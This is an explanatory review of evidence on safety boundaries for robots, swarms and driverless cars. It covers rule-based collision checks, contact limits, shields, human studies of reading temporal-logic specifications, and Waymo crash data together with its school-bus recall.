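In a car factory, engineers guide each robot arm along its path by hand and check it for collisions, which can take weeks for a single work cell. Jafarian, Zare and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Interpretable AI for Concurrent Collision Detection in Industrial Robot Manipulators*, propose replacing part of the checking with short rules about joint angles. They worked with a simulated UR5, an arm with six joints, in a fixed cell:

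1. A physics simulator put the arm in 300,000 random postures and recorded which ones caused a collision.
2. Half of the postures trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each case.
3. Another program selected and merged conditions from those trees until 23 rules were left.
4. The other 150,000 postures served as the test.

Under one rule, a posture counts as a collision if the shoulder joint is below −90° and the elbow joint is above 45°. About 15% of the sampled range meets this condition. An engineer beside the cell can see the reason for this rule, because at those angles the upper arm hits an obstacle behind the robot. All 23 rules fit on one page. Checking a posture against them takes about 4 microseconds, which is some 23,000 times faster than the simulator, though Jafarian and colleagues had not optimised it.

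The rules are much less accurate than the forest they came from. When they catch most of the collisions, their precision is about 0.67, so about a third of the postures they reject are free. About half of all postures were collisions, so rejecting everything would give a precision of about 0.5. When the rules catch between 90% and 100% of the collisions, they also reject between 44% and 49% of the free postures, and their coverage is only a little over half. Jafarian and colleagues accept this because a path planner can try more postures with little computation.

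Missed collisions matter more, but the study only plots them on a graph and gives no rate. They cluster where the arm is close to an obstacle. A planner that looks for short paths will probably pass close to obstacles more often than random postures do, so the rules may miss a larger share of collisions in use than in the test. Jafarian and colleagues therefore recommend using the rules as a fast first filter and having the physics engine confirm each planned path before the arm moves. The safety decision then depends again on the engine, whose workings they describe as practically opaque to engineers. At the reported speed of 625 postures a minute, confirming a path at 100 points would take about ten seconds.

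It is also unclear whether an engineer can approve the rules one at a time. Each rule has a weight (0.83 for the shoulder-and-elbow rule), and the paper describes the weighted rules as together approximating the forest. But it also states that the deployed system uses no weights. If the system does use them, other rules can override a rule that looks correct.

All of these results come from simulation. The test set is so large that chance hardly affects the figures, but they do not account for differences between the virtual cell and a real one, such as a bracket mounted two centimetres from its place in the drawing. The method also assumes that nothing in the cell moves except the robot, so the rules cannot protect a worker who reaches into it.

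### Contact limits that failed when measured

Robots that share a space with people can follow the separation-distance rule described earlier or use power and force limiting, which permits contact as long as the force, pressure or energy stays below a limit for the body part touched. Several of these limits are short and easy to read, but laboratory measurements have shown some of them to be wrong.

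*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) lists three such cases from the final draft of the current ISO 10218. The draft sets the mass behind an impact at half the robot's total mass. Kirschner and colleagues showed that this is incorrect and that engineers should use the "reflected mass", the inertia a person would feel at the point and in the direction of contact. The draft also treats any contact as safe if the robot moves slower than 0.25 m/s, but in experiments heavy robots exceeded the force limits at that speed. In tests on skin outside the body, sharp or edged parts that clamped the skin damaged it below the draft's limits.

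The problem with the speed limit is that kinetic energy also depends on mass. At 0.25 m/s, an effective mass of 4 kg carries 0.125 joules and one of 20 kg carries 0.625 joules, so a single limit is safe for both only if it is set for the heavier one. All three limits were fixed in advance, and a standards committee had approved them. They were at least simple enough to test easily, since a laboratory can run a robot into a force sensor at 0.25 m/s and measure the force.

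### A shield for arms that work near people

A learned arm controller may change its mind at any moment, so engineers cannot check its path beforehand. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, put a shield around such controllers that checks the next fraction of a second instead:

1. The controller proposes an action, which the shield translates into a target for the arm.
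2. The shield plans one short step towards the target, followed by a complete braking manoeuvre along the same path.
3. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy during that time, and all the space each part of the person's body could reach at up to 1.6 m/s.
4. If the two do not overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do, it carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed the check.

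The arm therefore always has a checked stop available, and the proof uses the same induction as for a car with a safe gap. If the step and the braking take 0.3 s, a hand could travel 0.48 m, and the shield has to keep that space clear. If they take 0.1 s, the distance falls to 0.16 m. A slowly moving arm takes less time to brake, so it can keep working with a person close by. Thumm and colleagues put the distance at roughly 0.2 m for methods of this kind.

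The first version of the shield prevents all contact with a moving robot, which rules out tasks such as working hand in hand. The 2024 version, SARA shield, permits contact if the arm is slow enough. It first determines whether the arm could clamp a body part or the person could move away freely. In experiments, unclamped contact caused critical skin injuries only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times those in clamped contact. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, the same mass could carry 25 to 400 times as much energy. A shield that cannot distinguish the two cases must always assume clamping and slow the arm accordingly.

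The resulting condition requires that, for each pair of robot part and body part, either the two cannot touch or the robot part's energy is below the injury limit for that pair. A reviewer can read this short condition and the table of limits, but needs a computer to determine whether the two parts can touch.

Thumm and colleagues used motion tracking to locate the person in their experiments. They report that the arm's energy during contact stayed below the injury thresholds, and that the arm performed significantly better than with earlier safety methods. This is evidence that the calculation works on their equipment. The guarantee assumes known limits on the error and delay in the measured position. The team says laser scanners or depth cameras could replace motion tracking, but an engineer would first have to establish those limits for each sensor. Measuring energy does not test whether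 the thresholds prevent injury. The thresholds come from separate studies of pain and skin damage, whose results vary widely, as the team acknowledges. SARA shield limits only the impact, defined as the first half-second of contact, so another mechanism has to release a person whom the arm has trapped.

Shields also rely on assumptions about how people move. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) describes a shield whose designers used simulated people to choose settings aggressive enough for the robot to reach its goal. Eighteen real people then used a keyboard to steer against the shielded robot, which was still simulated. The paper suggests that more cautious settings than these, tuned to data from the real drivers, could ensure safety in practice.

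### Thousands of experiments on the Robotarium

The longest hardware record for a barrier function applied to other people's code comes from the Robotarium, the Georgia Institute of Technology's swarm testbed for outside users. Its designers could not vet every program. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (Pickem, Wang and colleagues, 2016) argues that safety had to be part of the design without restricting too much what users could upload. One visiting team's algorithm treated the robots as points on a plane and had no collision avoidance. *The Robotarium* reports that the algorithm ran successfully because the barrier certificates corrected its commands and another routine translated them for wheeled robots.

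*Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt, 2019) reports that hundreds of people had used the testbed for thousands of experiments by 2019. Robots sometimes collided even though the barrier functions were active, because wheels slipped and radio messages were lost. The theorem was correct, but it assumed that robots always do what the program tells them, so the equations behind the proof included neither problem. A human operator had to flag each affected experiment so that it could run again.

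Emam and colleagues added the missing disturbances to the barrier condition. They represent the disturbances by a few extreme cases, such as the most a wheel might slip in either direction, and require the condition to hold for the worst one. A disturbance between two extremes is never more harmful than the worse of the two, so the program has to check only the extremes. This keeps the calculation fast enough for a testbed that needs new commands for 40 robots 60 times a second.

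In the earlier example of two approaching robots with 0.2 m/s of spare speed left, the original rule let the spare speed fall by at most 0.008 m/s per second. If slipping wheels could use up another 0.1 m/s per second, the robots' commands must raise the spare speed by at least 0.092 m/s per second. The robots then have to back off, whereas the original rule would still have let them close in slowly.

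Emam and colleagues tested the new version in a long-term experiment on the real robots and report that the testbed needed less human supervision. But the guarantee now depends on the assumed worst slip, so a rule fixed in advance again has a threshold that someone must choose, most likely from measurements. A robot on a dustier floor may slip more than assumed.

A collision rate also cannot be calculated from the phrase "thousands of experiments". It would require counts of the collisions and of the times the robots came close enough to need the barrier, since an experiment in which six robots form a wide circle hardly tests the barrier.

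### Twice the robots, 87 times the contacts

Crowding is a harder test for a swarm. Shrestha, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots*, using simulations of a real vibrating robot 6 cm long and 3 cm wide. The simulated robots followed a moving light for 15 minutes in a square arena 80 cm across. Ten times a second, each robot planned its next two seconds using the plans of up to five neighbours. Engineers wrote the controller, but a program tuned its weights. The controller is designed to keep the centres of any two robots at least 7 cm apart.

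Swarms of 25 robots averaged one contact per run, swarms of 50 about 420, and swarms of 100 about 36,500. A robot in the swarm of 50 touched another about once every 54 seconds, and a robot in the swarm of 100 about once every 1.2 seconds. Going from 50 to 100 robots increased contacts 87-fold but the number of pairs only about fourfold, from 1,225 to 4,950, so each pair must have touched more than 20 times as often on average.

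Shrestha and colleagues compared six versions of the safety limit in the same simulator. A "strict" limit allows no violations, while a "soft" one allows but penalises them so that the program always finds some command.

| Safety limit | Contacts with 25 robots | Contacts with 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Strict minimum distance | 67 | 90,608 |
| Strict limit on how fast the margin shrinks | 58 | 99,704 |
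| Soft minimum distance | 5 | 116,979 |
| Soft distance and soft shrinking limit | 2 | 49,251 |
| The same, with the shrinking limit applied to a point ahead of the robot | 1 | 36,505 |
| The same, with the shrinking limit checked two steps ahead | 2 | 40,628 |

The strict limits did worst in the small swarm. In 8% to 10% of cases no command satisfied them, and the robot fell back on a simpler rule that pulls it towards its goal and pushes it away from other robots, obstacles and walls. In a swarm of 25 robots, the soft minimum distance led to far fewer contacts, but in a swarm of 100 it led to the most, even though its program almost always found a command. Someone who tested only a small swarm could have picked the limit that fails worst in a large swarm. The best version measures from a point ahead of the robot, so the robot can steer round a neighbour as well as brake. Shrestha and colleagues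 caution that they did not tune all six equally carefully.

The number of contacts also depends on the task. With the best limit, 100 robots made about 350 contacts when circling the light and about 37,000 when moving towards it. An operator therefore cannot rely on a maximum swarm size established for one task when the robots perform another. The contacts were mild because a separate routine pushed the robots apart as soon as they overlapped, and the robots were too small to hurt anyone. Heavier robots that obeyed the same kind of limit could injure people.

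### Why a limit for pairs can fail in a crowd

Each limit in the table applies to a pair of robots. Suppose robots A, B and C stand in a row, with their centres exactly 7 cm apart. The crowd behind A pushes it towards B at 1 cm/s, and C is stuck against a wall. B has to move towards C at 1 cm/s or more to keep its distance from A, but it can't move towards C at all if it is to keep its distance from C. No speed satisfies both limits, although B could satisfy either one alone.

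With a strict limit, the program has no solution here. With a soft limit whose penalty grows with the square of the violation, the lowest-penalty solution splits the violation between the two gaps. B moves at 0.5 cm/s, and both gaps shrink at that rate. If the robots are standing end to end, they touch two seconds later.

The theorem for barrier certificates does not cover such conflicts, which are rare in a sparse swarm. As the swarm gets denser, more robots have neighbours on opposite sides, and one robot's retreat takes up space that another needed. Shrestha and colleagues' robots were further limited because the program kept them moving at 1 cm/s or faster, so they could not stop, and because their information about their neighbours' plans was a tenth of a second old. A factory arm can always stop, so the proof for the arm shield still holds when a person comes close from any side.

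### A learned swarm in a narrow corridor

*Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) describes simulated robots with a learned controller and no safety envelope. Each robot steered with a small neural network whose only input was a camera image. Two training methods, CEM and CMA-ES, repeatedly created variants of the network and built on the best ones. Training used four robots and ended a run at the first collision, which strongly favored networks that kept the robots from hitting one another.

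Díez and Aznar then put up to 16 robots into an unfamiliar corridor with a narrow passage, without retraining. The table shows the share of time when at least two robots were colliding, averaged over 100 runs. The last column is for a controller with a laser distance sensor instead of a camera.

| Robots | Pairs | CEM network | CMA-ES network | Laser sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.13% | 0.45% | 0.37% |
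| 4 | 6 | 0.78% | 2.06% | 1.86% |
| 8 | 28 | 4.35% | 11.29% | 6.81% |
| 16 | 120 | 15.95% | 34.57% | 20.25% |

The figure of almost 35% is the share of time with a collision somewhere among 16 robots, the most crowded setting, under the CMA-ES network. It is not the share of robots that crashed or of encounters that ended in a collision. If each pair collided as often as in the runs with four robots, and independently of the others, there would be a collision somewhere among 16 robots 34% of the time under the CMA-ES network and 15% under the CEM network. The larger number of pairs is therefore enough to explain these results, but it explains only a small part of the increase among the miniature robots.

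The total still matters to an operator. A controller that looks acceptable in a two-robot test, with a collision 0.45% of the time, is not acceptable for a fleet of 16. But Díez and Aznar suggest that 16 may be the best number for this corridor, because the larger swarm explored more of it.

### From the simulator to the machine

Both crowding studies list tests on physical robots as a next step. Shrestha and colleagues' simulator moves the robots by geometry alone, without friction or uneven motors, which matter a good deal for robots that move by vibrating. Wheel slip in the Robotarium suggests that physical robots would make more contacts than the simulation predicts, but only physical tests can show how many more.

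Díez and Aznar added random noise to the sensor readings in the training corridor to imitate one difference between simulation and hardware. With clean images, the CMA-ES network collided 2.41% of the time and the CEM network 2.69%. With 15% noise, the CMA-ES network's collision rate rose to 5.26% and it explored only half as much as before, while the CEM network's collision rate was 2.94%. Noise reversed which network was safer, so a simulator's ranking of controllers may not hold on real cameras. This comparison was still simulated, and real images also suffer from glare, blur and dirt.

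The results also depended on how the tests handled collisions. In the main test, robots could keep driving after a collision. When a collision stopped a robot for good, the CEM network's average coverage fell from about 20 of the corridor's 22 sections to 11, and the CMA-ES network's fell from 19 to 14, which again reversed their order. Which test is more realistic depends on how well the physical robot withstands collisions.

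Controllers trained in simulation can still work on real robots. Díez and Aznar cite work by Batra and colleagues, who trained controllers for drone swarms in simulation and transferred them successfully to several small real drones. However, the corridor results suggest that a larger fleet needs its own test.

### What a small laboratory trial can establish

Impact tests at 0.25 m/s were enough to cast doubt on a rule for every heavy robot, but showing that harm is rare takes far more data. Suppose a person comes within reach of an arm 100 times a day. If a laboratory stages 500 such approaches without an injury, the 3/n limit implies that the injury rate is probably below 0.6% per approach. At that rate, there could still be an injury every other day. If the employer wants fewer than one injury in ten years, at 250 working days a year, the rate must be below one in 250,000 approaches. Supporting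 that claim would take a trial of 750,000 approaches without an injury, equivalent to 30 years of work in that cell.

A shield that worked with all 18 people in a study could still fail with up to 15% of the population, and repeating the trial with the same people would not lower that figure. Volunteers who know they are testing a safety system may also move more carefully than tired workers would.

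Small trials are more useful for checking the premises of a proof. Every stop of an arm gives a stopping distance, whether or not anyone is nearby, and every camera frame gives a position error. But the largest value in a small sample is a poor upper limit. After 30 stops under the same conditions, there is a 1 in 31 chance that the next one will be longer than all of them. An automatic rig that makes one stop a minute can collect 3,000 in 50 hours. If all of them are shorter than the distance the rule allows, probably fewer than one stop in a thousand is longer, at least for that arm with that load.

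## Experiments with people: can reviewers check a readable boundary?

Calling a rule interpretable makes a claim about its readers that an experiment can test, but few researchers run one. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable. Temporal logic is a formal language for stating what a system must do and when. Of the 25 relevant papers, three cited research on people to support the description, and none involved asking anyone except its authors to read the formulas.

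Siu and colleagues quote one formula that a program had learned from data, and call it a simple case. In plain words, it has two parts:

- If z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, the speed v_y must be at least 3.31 at every moment from 473 to 490.
- If z reaches 1.69 even once in that period, y must be below 10.54 at some moment from 473 to 491.

Both sentences are clear, but a hurried reader could miss that y needs to be below 10.54 for only an instant. The wording also doesn't show whether 1.69 is the right number or whether the formula should include something else.

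### Judging whether a robot will stay out of trouble

Siu and colleagues tested 62 people, 13 of whom said they knew formal methods well. Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification that limited how the blue team could move. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home without being caught by red players, who stood still. A specification was valid only if every plan it permitted would win. Suppose a specification required blue to reach the flag by step 10 and be home by step 20, but did not forbid the square next to a red player. Many permitted plans would win, but a plan that used that square would lose, so the specification would be invalid.

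Each participant judged 30 specifications from a pool of 60, half of them valid. They could call each one valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because a permitted plan could lose. Average accuracy was 45%. Random guessing would have scored 33%, and someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The specifications came as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but no format led to significantly better accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the only problem. This result matters for systems such as the one in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), which translates a person's request into a formula and then back into plain language for non-experts to correct. Comparing a sentence with one's own request may be easier than working out everything a specification permits, but that also needs testing.

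Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they were usually wrong about specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people found one winning plan and stopped looking. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

### Asking reviewers to show their work

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve these results with a teaching method. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a similar game, this time only as valid or invalid. One group just read the specifications. A second had to draw three winning paths before calling a specification valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. A third did the same with a runtime monitor that rejected any path the specification did not allow.

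| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Guessing would have scored 50%. The groups did not differ significantly, but each had fewer than 20 people, so the data are compatible with feedback adding about 16 points or slightly lowering accuracy. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy between 60% and 70% unacceptable for most practical uses. More reviewers would help only a little. If three people are each right 65% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 72% of the time, and less often if they tend to make the same mistakes. (The earlier bias towards "valid" was not significant in this study, so it may depend on the set-up.)

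The drawn paths suggest that understanding a specification and judging it are different skills. When people wrongly accepted a faulty specification, their example paths usually obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to use it but missed a losing path that it permitted. Paths drawn by people who correctly rejected a faulty specification obeyed it less often, so some of them based the right answer on a losing path that the specification forbade.

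One participant imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and checked whether the specification would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

### Four tasks for a reader

Reviewers have to do several tasks to judge a boundary "valid" or "invalid". The table lists them separately, using the fleet rule "margin above 7 cm and relaxation time at most 0.79 s" as an example.

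| Task | Example question | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what the rule permits | Does it admit a run with a margin of 8 cm and a relaxation time of 0.9 s? | Several |
| Spot a missing condition | Should it also require the robots to slow down early? | Indirect |
| Spot a wrong threshold | Should 7 cm be 12 cm? | None that isolates this task |
| Decide whether to trust the system | Can the fleet run without a second safeguard? | Mostly ratings of trust or confidence |

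Prediction is the easiest to test because the rule determines the correct answer. Even trained people make mistakes. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Little Tricky Logic* that researchers in formal methods and robotics made errors similar to those of students learning temporal logic. Common errors included misreading "finally" and "until".

Some specifications in the two game experiments may have been invalid because of a wrong number and others because of a missing condition, but the published results do not separate the two. An experiment could separate them by giving reviewers copies of a working rule, some intact, some with a condition removed, and some with a threshold changed. A reader without data on the machine may be unable to tell whether a limit should be 7 cm or 12 cm, though an engineer might notice one that is wildly wrong.

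### When a clear model hides what it leaves out

The best evidence on missing conditions comes from four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated flat prices with the help of a formula (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*). Within each experiment, everyone priced the same flats. The formula used either two quantities or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions.

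People who saw the coefficients of the two-quantity formula were best at predicting its output. Those who saw all eight coefficients were worst, so showing the coefficients helped only when there were few of them.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms far too high. All participants could see the number of bedrooms, but in the first two experiments, those who could also see the coefficients corrected this price less than those who could not. The team suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual combination of rooms. The difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out that combination. It was also absent when participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the formula.

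Both remedies would be easy to try with safety envelopes. Reviewers could list the conditions they expect before they read the rule, and software could flag unusual cases. But these participants were members of the public pricing flats, so safety engineers may behave differently.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the misleading flats by noticing from the coefficients how heavily the formula weighted bathrooms. They point out that this would have been harder with an opaque model. A specialist with time to search for weaknesses can therefore benefit from a readable model even if a casual user does not.

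### Trusting the right system

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of a learned controller on 270 students and online workers. The simulated controller had to steer past obstacles to a goal while an attacker forced it to take harmful actions. Some participants saw estimates of reward and risk for single states, some saw a graph summarising the controller's overall strategy, and some saw both. They were then asked what the controller would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

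| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected controller | Correct answers, controller with a safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for single states | 48% | 69% |
| Graph of the strategy | 60% | 74% |
| Both | 60% | 77% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, but it did no better than the graph alone for the unprotected controller, where a reviewer most needs help. With 90 people per explanation, chance could easily produce the small difference in the last column. The paper also reports 40.2% for the graph with one of the three safety mechanisms, which conflicts with its average of 74%, because that average requires about 68% there.

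Participants also had to choose the safer of two controllers, and between 40% and 93% chose correctly, depending on the group of 30. They had already watched videos in which the unprotected controller failed and the protected one succeeded. Every group received some explanation, so the study cannot show how many people would have chosen correctly from the videos alone.

Other studies ask people to rate their trust. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning worked out which action a decision tree would take in the game Ms. Pac-Man, then rated how much they trusted the tree. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) used a similar design in *ReShap*. Their decision trees for such games take as input 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, so a person could follow the branches correctly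 without knowing what any of the numbers means.

A high rating is good only if the system deserves it. A better test is whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In both game experiments, their confidence differed little or not at all.

### Engineers and operators

There seems to be no published experiment in which practising safety engineers look for faults in a robot's safety envelope. The closest recent study with robot users is *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). Its 27 participants, who had varying experience with robots, were staff and PhD students at Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They supervised a simulated robot exploring a tunnel and decided when to intervene, which takes a different skill from reading the robot's rules.

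*AutoSpec* (2026) asked people about learned safety rules, though the rules were for software agents built on language models. Participants compared the rules with the decisions of a language model used as a classifier. With the rules, they could identify which condition had blocked an action and reason about what would have changed the result. The language model's explanations were fluent but left the boundary unclear. This comparison favors short rules, because explaining why a rule blocked something is easier than noticing what it fails to block.

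### Does a shorter rule help?

Because experiments with people are expensive, researchers often count rules, conditions or nodes instead, as Rieder and colleagues did for their shield explanations. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts the final branches of a tree and acknowledges that controlled user studies are still needed. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses computing time and memory to estimate how easily a person could work out a controller's actions.

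These measures are poor evidence that a reviewer can find a rule's faults, though they may be reasonable measures of how hard the rule is to follow. In both game experiments, neither the length of a specification nor its nesting significantly predicted whether people judged it correctly. Length may still matter, because Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors with complex specifications, and all their specifications were short compared with those for real robots. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected how well people could identify the more accurate of two models.

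A count can even reward a mistake. Deleting a condition always makes a rule shorter, including when that condition was the one preventing collisions.

Defenders of short rules can reply that a computer can check them even if people cannot. Hurley and colleagues' monitor rejected 108 of the 506 paths that participants submitted, and a solver found the losing game in the 31-node Pong tree described earlier. A program could also have done the participants' whole task by searching the small grid for a permitted path that loses.

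This is a good reason to write rules in a form that a program can check, but the program also needs a model of the machine and a precise definition of harm. Hurley and colleagues used winning the game, which was easy to define, as a stand-in for aims that are much harder to write down, such as watching out for nearby cyclists. If the model doesn't include cyclists, the program cannot detect that a rule omits them.

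Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could generate edge cases, which only just satisfy a specification, and show them to a reviewer. For the fleet rule, it might replay a run with a margin of 7.1 cm and a relaxation time of 0.78 s. The reviewer would then judge one run at a time instead of imagining everything the rule permits. People may be better at judging single runs. Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman's data and found that Greenman's participants matched single sequences of events to formulas more accurately than Siu's participants judged whole specifications. But Greenman's participants had more training and only two answers to choose from, so the comparison is weak. Hurley and colleagues did not test whether edge cases help reviewers find more faults.

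## Deployed systems: operating records, accident investigations and approval

Reviewers, solvers and simulators can check a boundary only against situations that someone has thought of or programmed. Deployed systems also encounter situations that no one anticipated, such as a flooded lane or a school bus that has stopped to let children off. Driverless taxis have by far the largest public record, because US operators must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For industrial arms and drone swarms, the public evidence comes mostly from investigations of individual accidents.

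### Crash rates of driverless taxis

The newest comparison with human drivers is from Waymo, the largest operator, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human baseline uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the same areas, with more weight on the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The first three rows of the table convert its published rates into approximate numbers of crashes.

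| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. In a separate study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

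Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. But the Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles, as Collision Repair Mag points out, and human drivers crashing at the overall human rate would have about two crashes over that distance.

Empty cars complicate the injury figures because they have nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found no passengers in 52% of driverless crashes reported to NHTSA. Among the more severe crashes he compared, 28% of those with driverless cars caused an injury, against 66% of those with human drivers. When he counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless share rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good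 reply, and the airbag figures also need no correction for injuries not reported to the police.

Both comparisons leave out freeways and cover only one company, so they don't show how a different learned driver would perform. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, which they estimated to be roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

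### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are too rare for the same treatment. Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated the necessary mileage in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/n limit from the section on statistical guarantees, solved for the number of miles n at this rate p, gives

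n = 3 / p = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death demonstrates with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the fleet must drive about 435 million miles to demonstrate the same limit.

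Waymo's mileage is now close to the first figure, but its table combines deaths with serious injuries. The upper limit on its rate of fatal crashes would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of its three crashes in that category was fatal, and about 2.9 if all three were. The national figure is also a doubtful comparison for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

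The objection that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised to test mileage applies here too, because Waymo's total pools many software releases.

### Why the average does not validate a boundary

If one badly set boundary had caused 20 extra injury crashes, Waymo's total without them would have been 163 instead of 183, and its reduction 84% instead of 82%. Nobody could detect the bad boundary from a change that small, and the figures leave out boundary failures that don't cause a crash.

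Jang found that, in rear-end crashes above a set level of severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. IIHS likewise found that Waymo's rate of running into the vehicle ahead was 91% lower than the human rate. This is good evidence that the cars rarely follow too closely to brake in time, though Jang notes that the ratio would make them look safer than they are if their abrupt braking caused others to hit them more often.

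An assessor cannot use the figures in Waymo's comparison to approve a following distance, because a long gap, fast brakes or good prediction could each have produced them. To validate a boundary, the assessor needs to know the threshold, how often the car reached it and what happened next. Companies seldom publish such thresholds, and Waymo's comparison contains none.

An assessor can also test one skill at a time. Liu and colleagues checked Autoware.Universe for 14 driving competencies and found that it had 6. Unlike a crash rate, this result shows developers what to repair. However, the test measures the behaviour of the complete car, not the rule that produced it.

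### A rule that another rule outranked

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The rule is short, and it was written long before driverless cars existed. Unlike the limits in most of the studies covered so far, it depends on a legal signal rather than a distance, so a car that passes the bus at walking pace with plenty of room still breaks it.

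Waymo's software included the rule about stopping for school buses, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some cars broke it. The software also had features to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, but the software determined that they were in the bus's way, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing.

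The limit was present and correctly worded, but the software did not enforce it. An engineer who reviewed only the text of the rule would have found nothing wrong, because the update changed a different part of the program. Testing the previous release would not have revealed the fault either. Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked the fault to 12 police citations and no collisions.

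The defective release was in wide use for about nine weeks. NHTSA said the fleet was driving roughly two million miles a week at the time, which comes to about 18 million miles over that period, or less than 7% of the mileage in Waymo's comparison.

The remedy changed the car's priorities so that it no longer puts getting out of the way above staying stopped. A shield would go further by checking the rule after every other part of the program has run. Both still depend on correctly recognising the bus and its signals. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, describes a failure of this kind in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with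 active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", so the rule did not keep the car stopped, and it drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 to examine whether the update fixed the problem, because most of the known incidents happened after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

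Waymo's safety chief also argued that its cars do better around school buses than people do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes him as saying that the cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. He may be right, but a comparison needs the number of encounters for both the cars and human drivers, and he did not give both.

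Austin's school district had asked Waymo for a much simpler boundary, keeping its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo could enforce that with just a clock and a map. The district said Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

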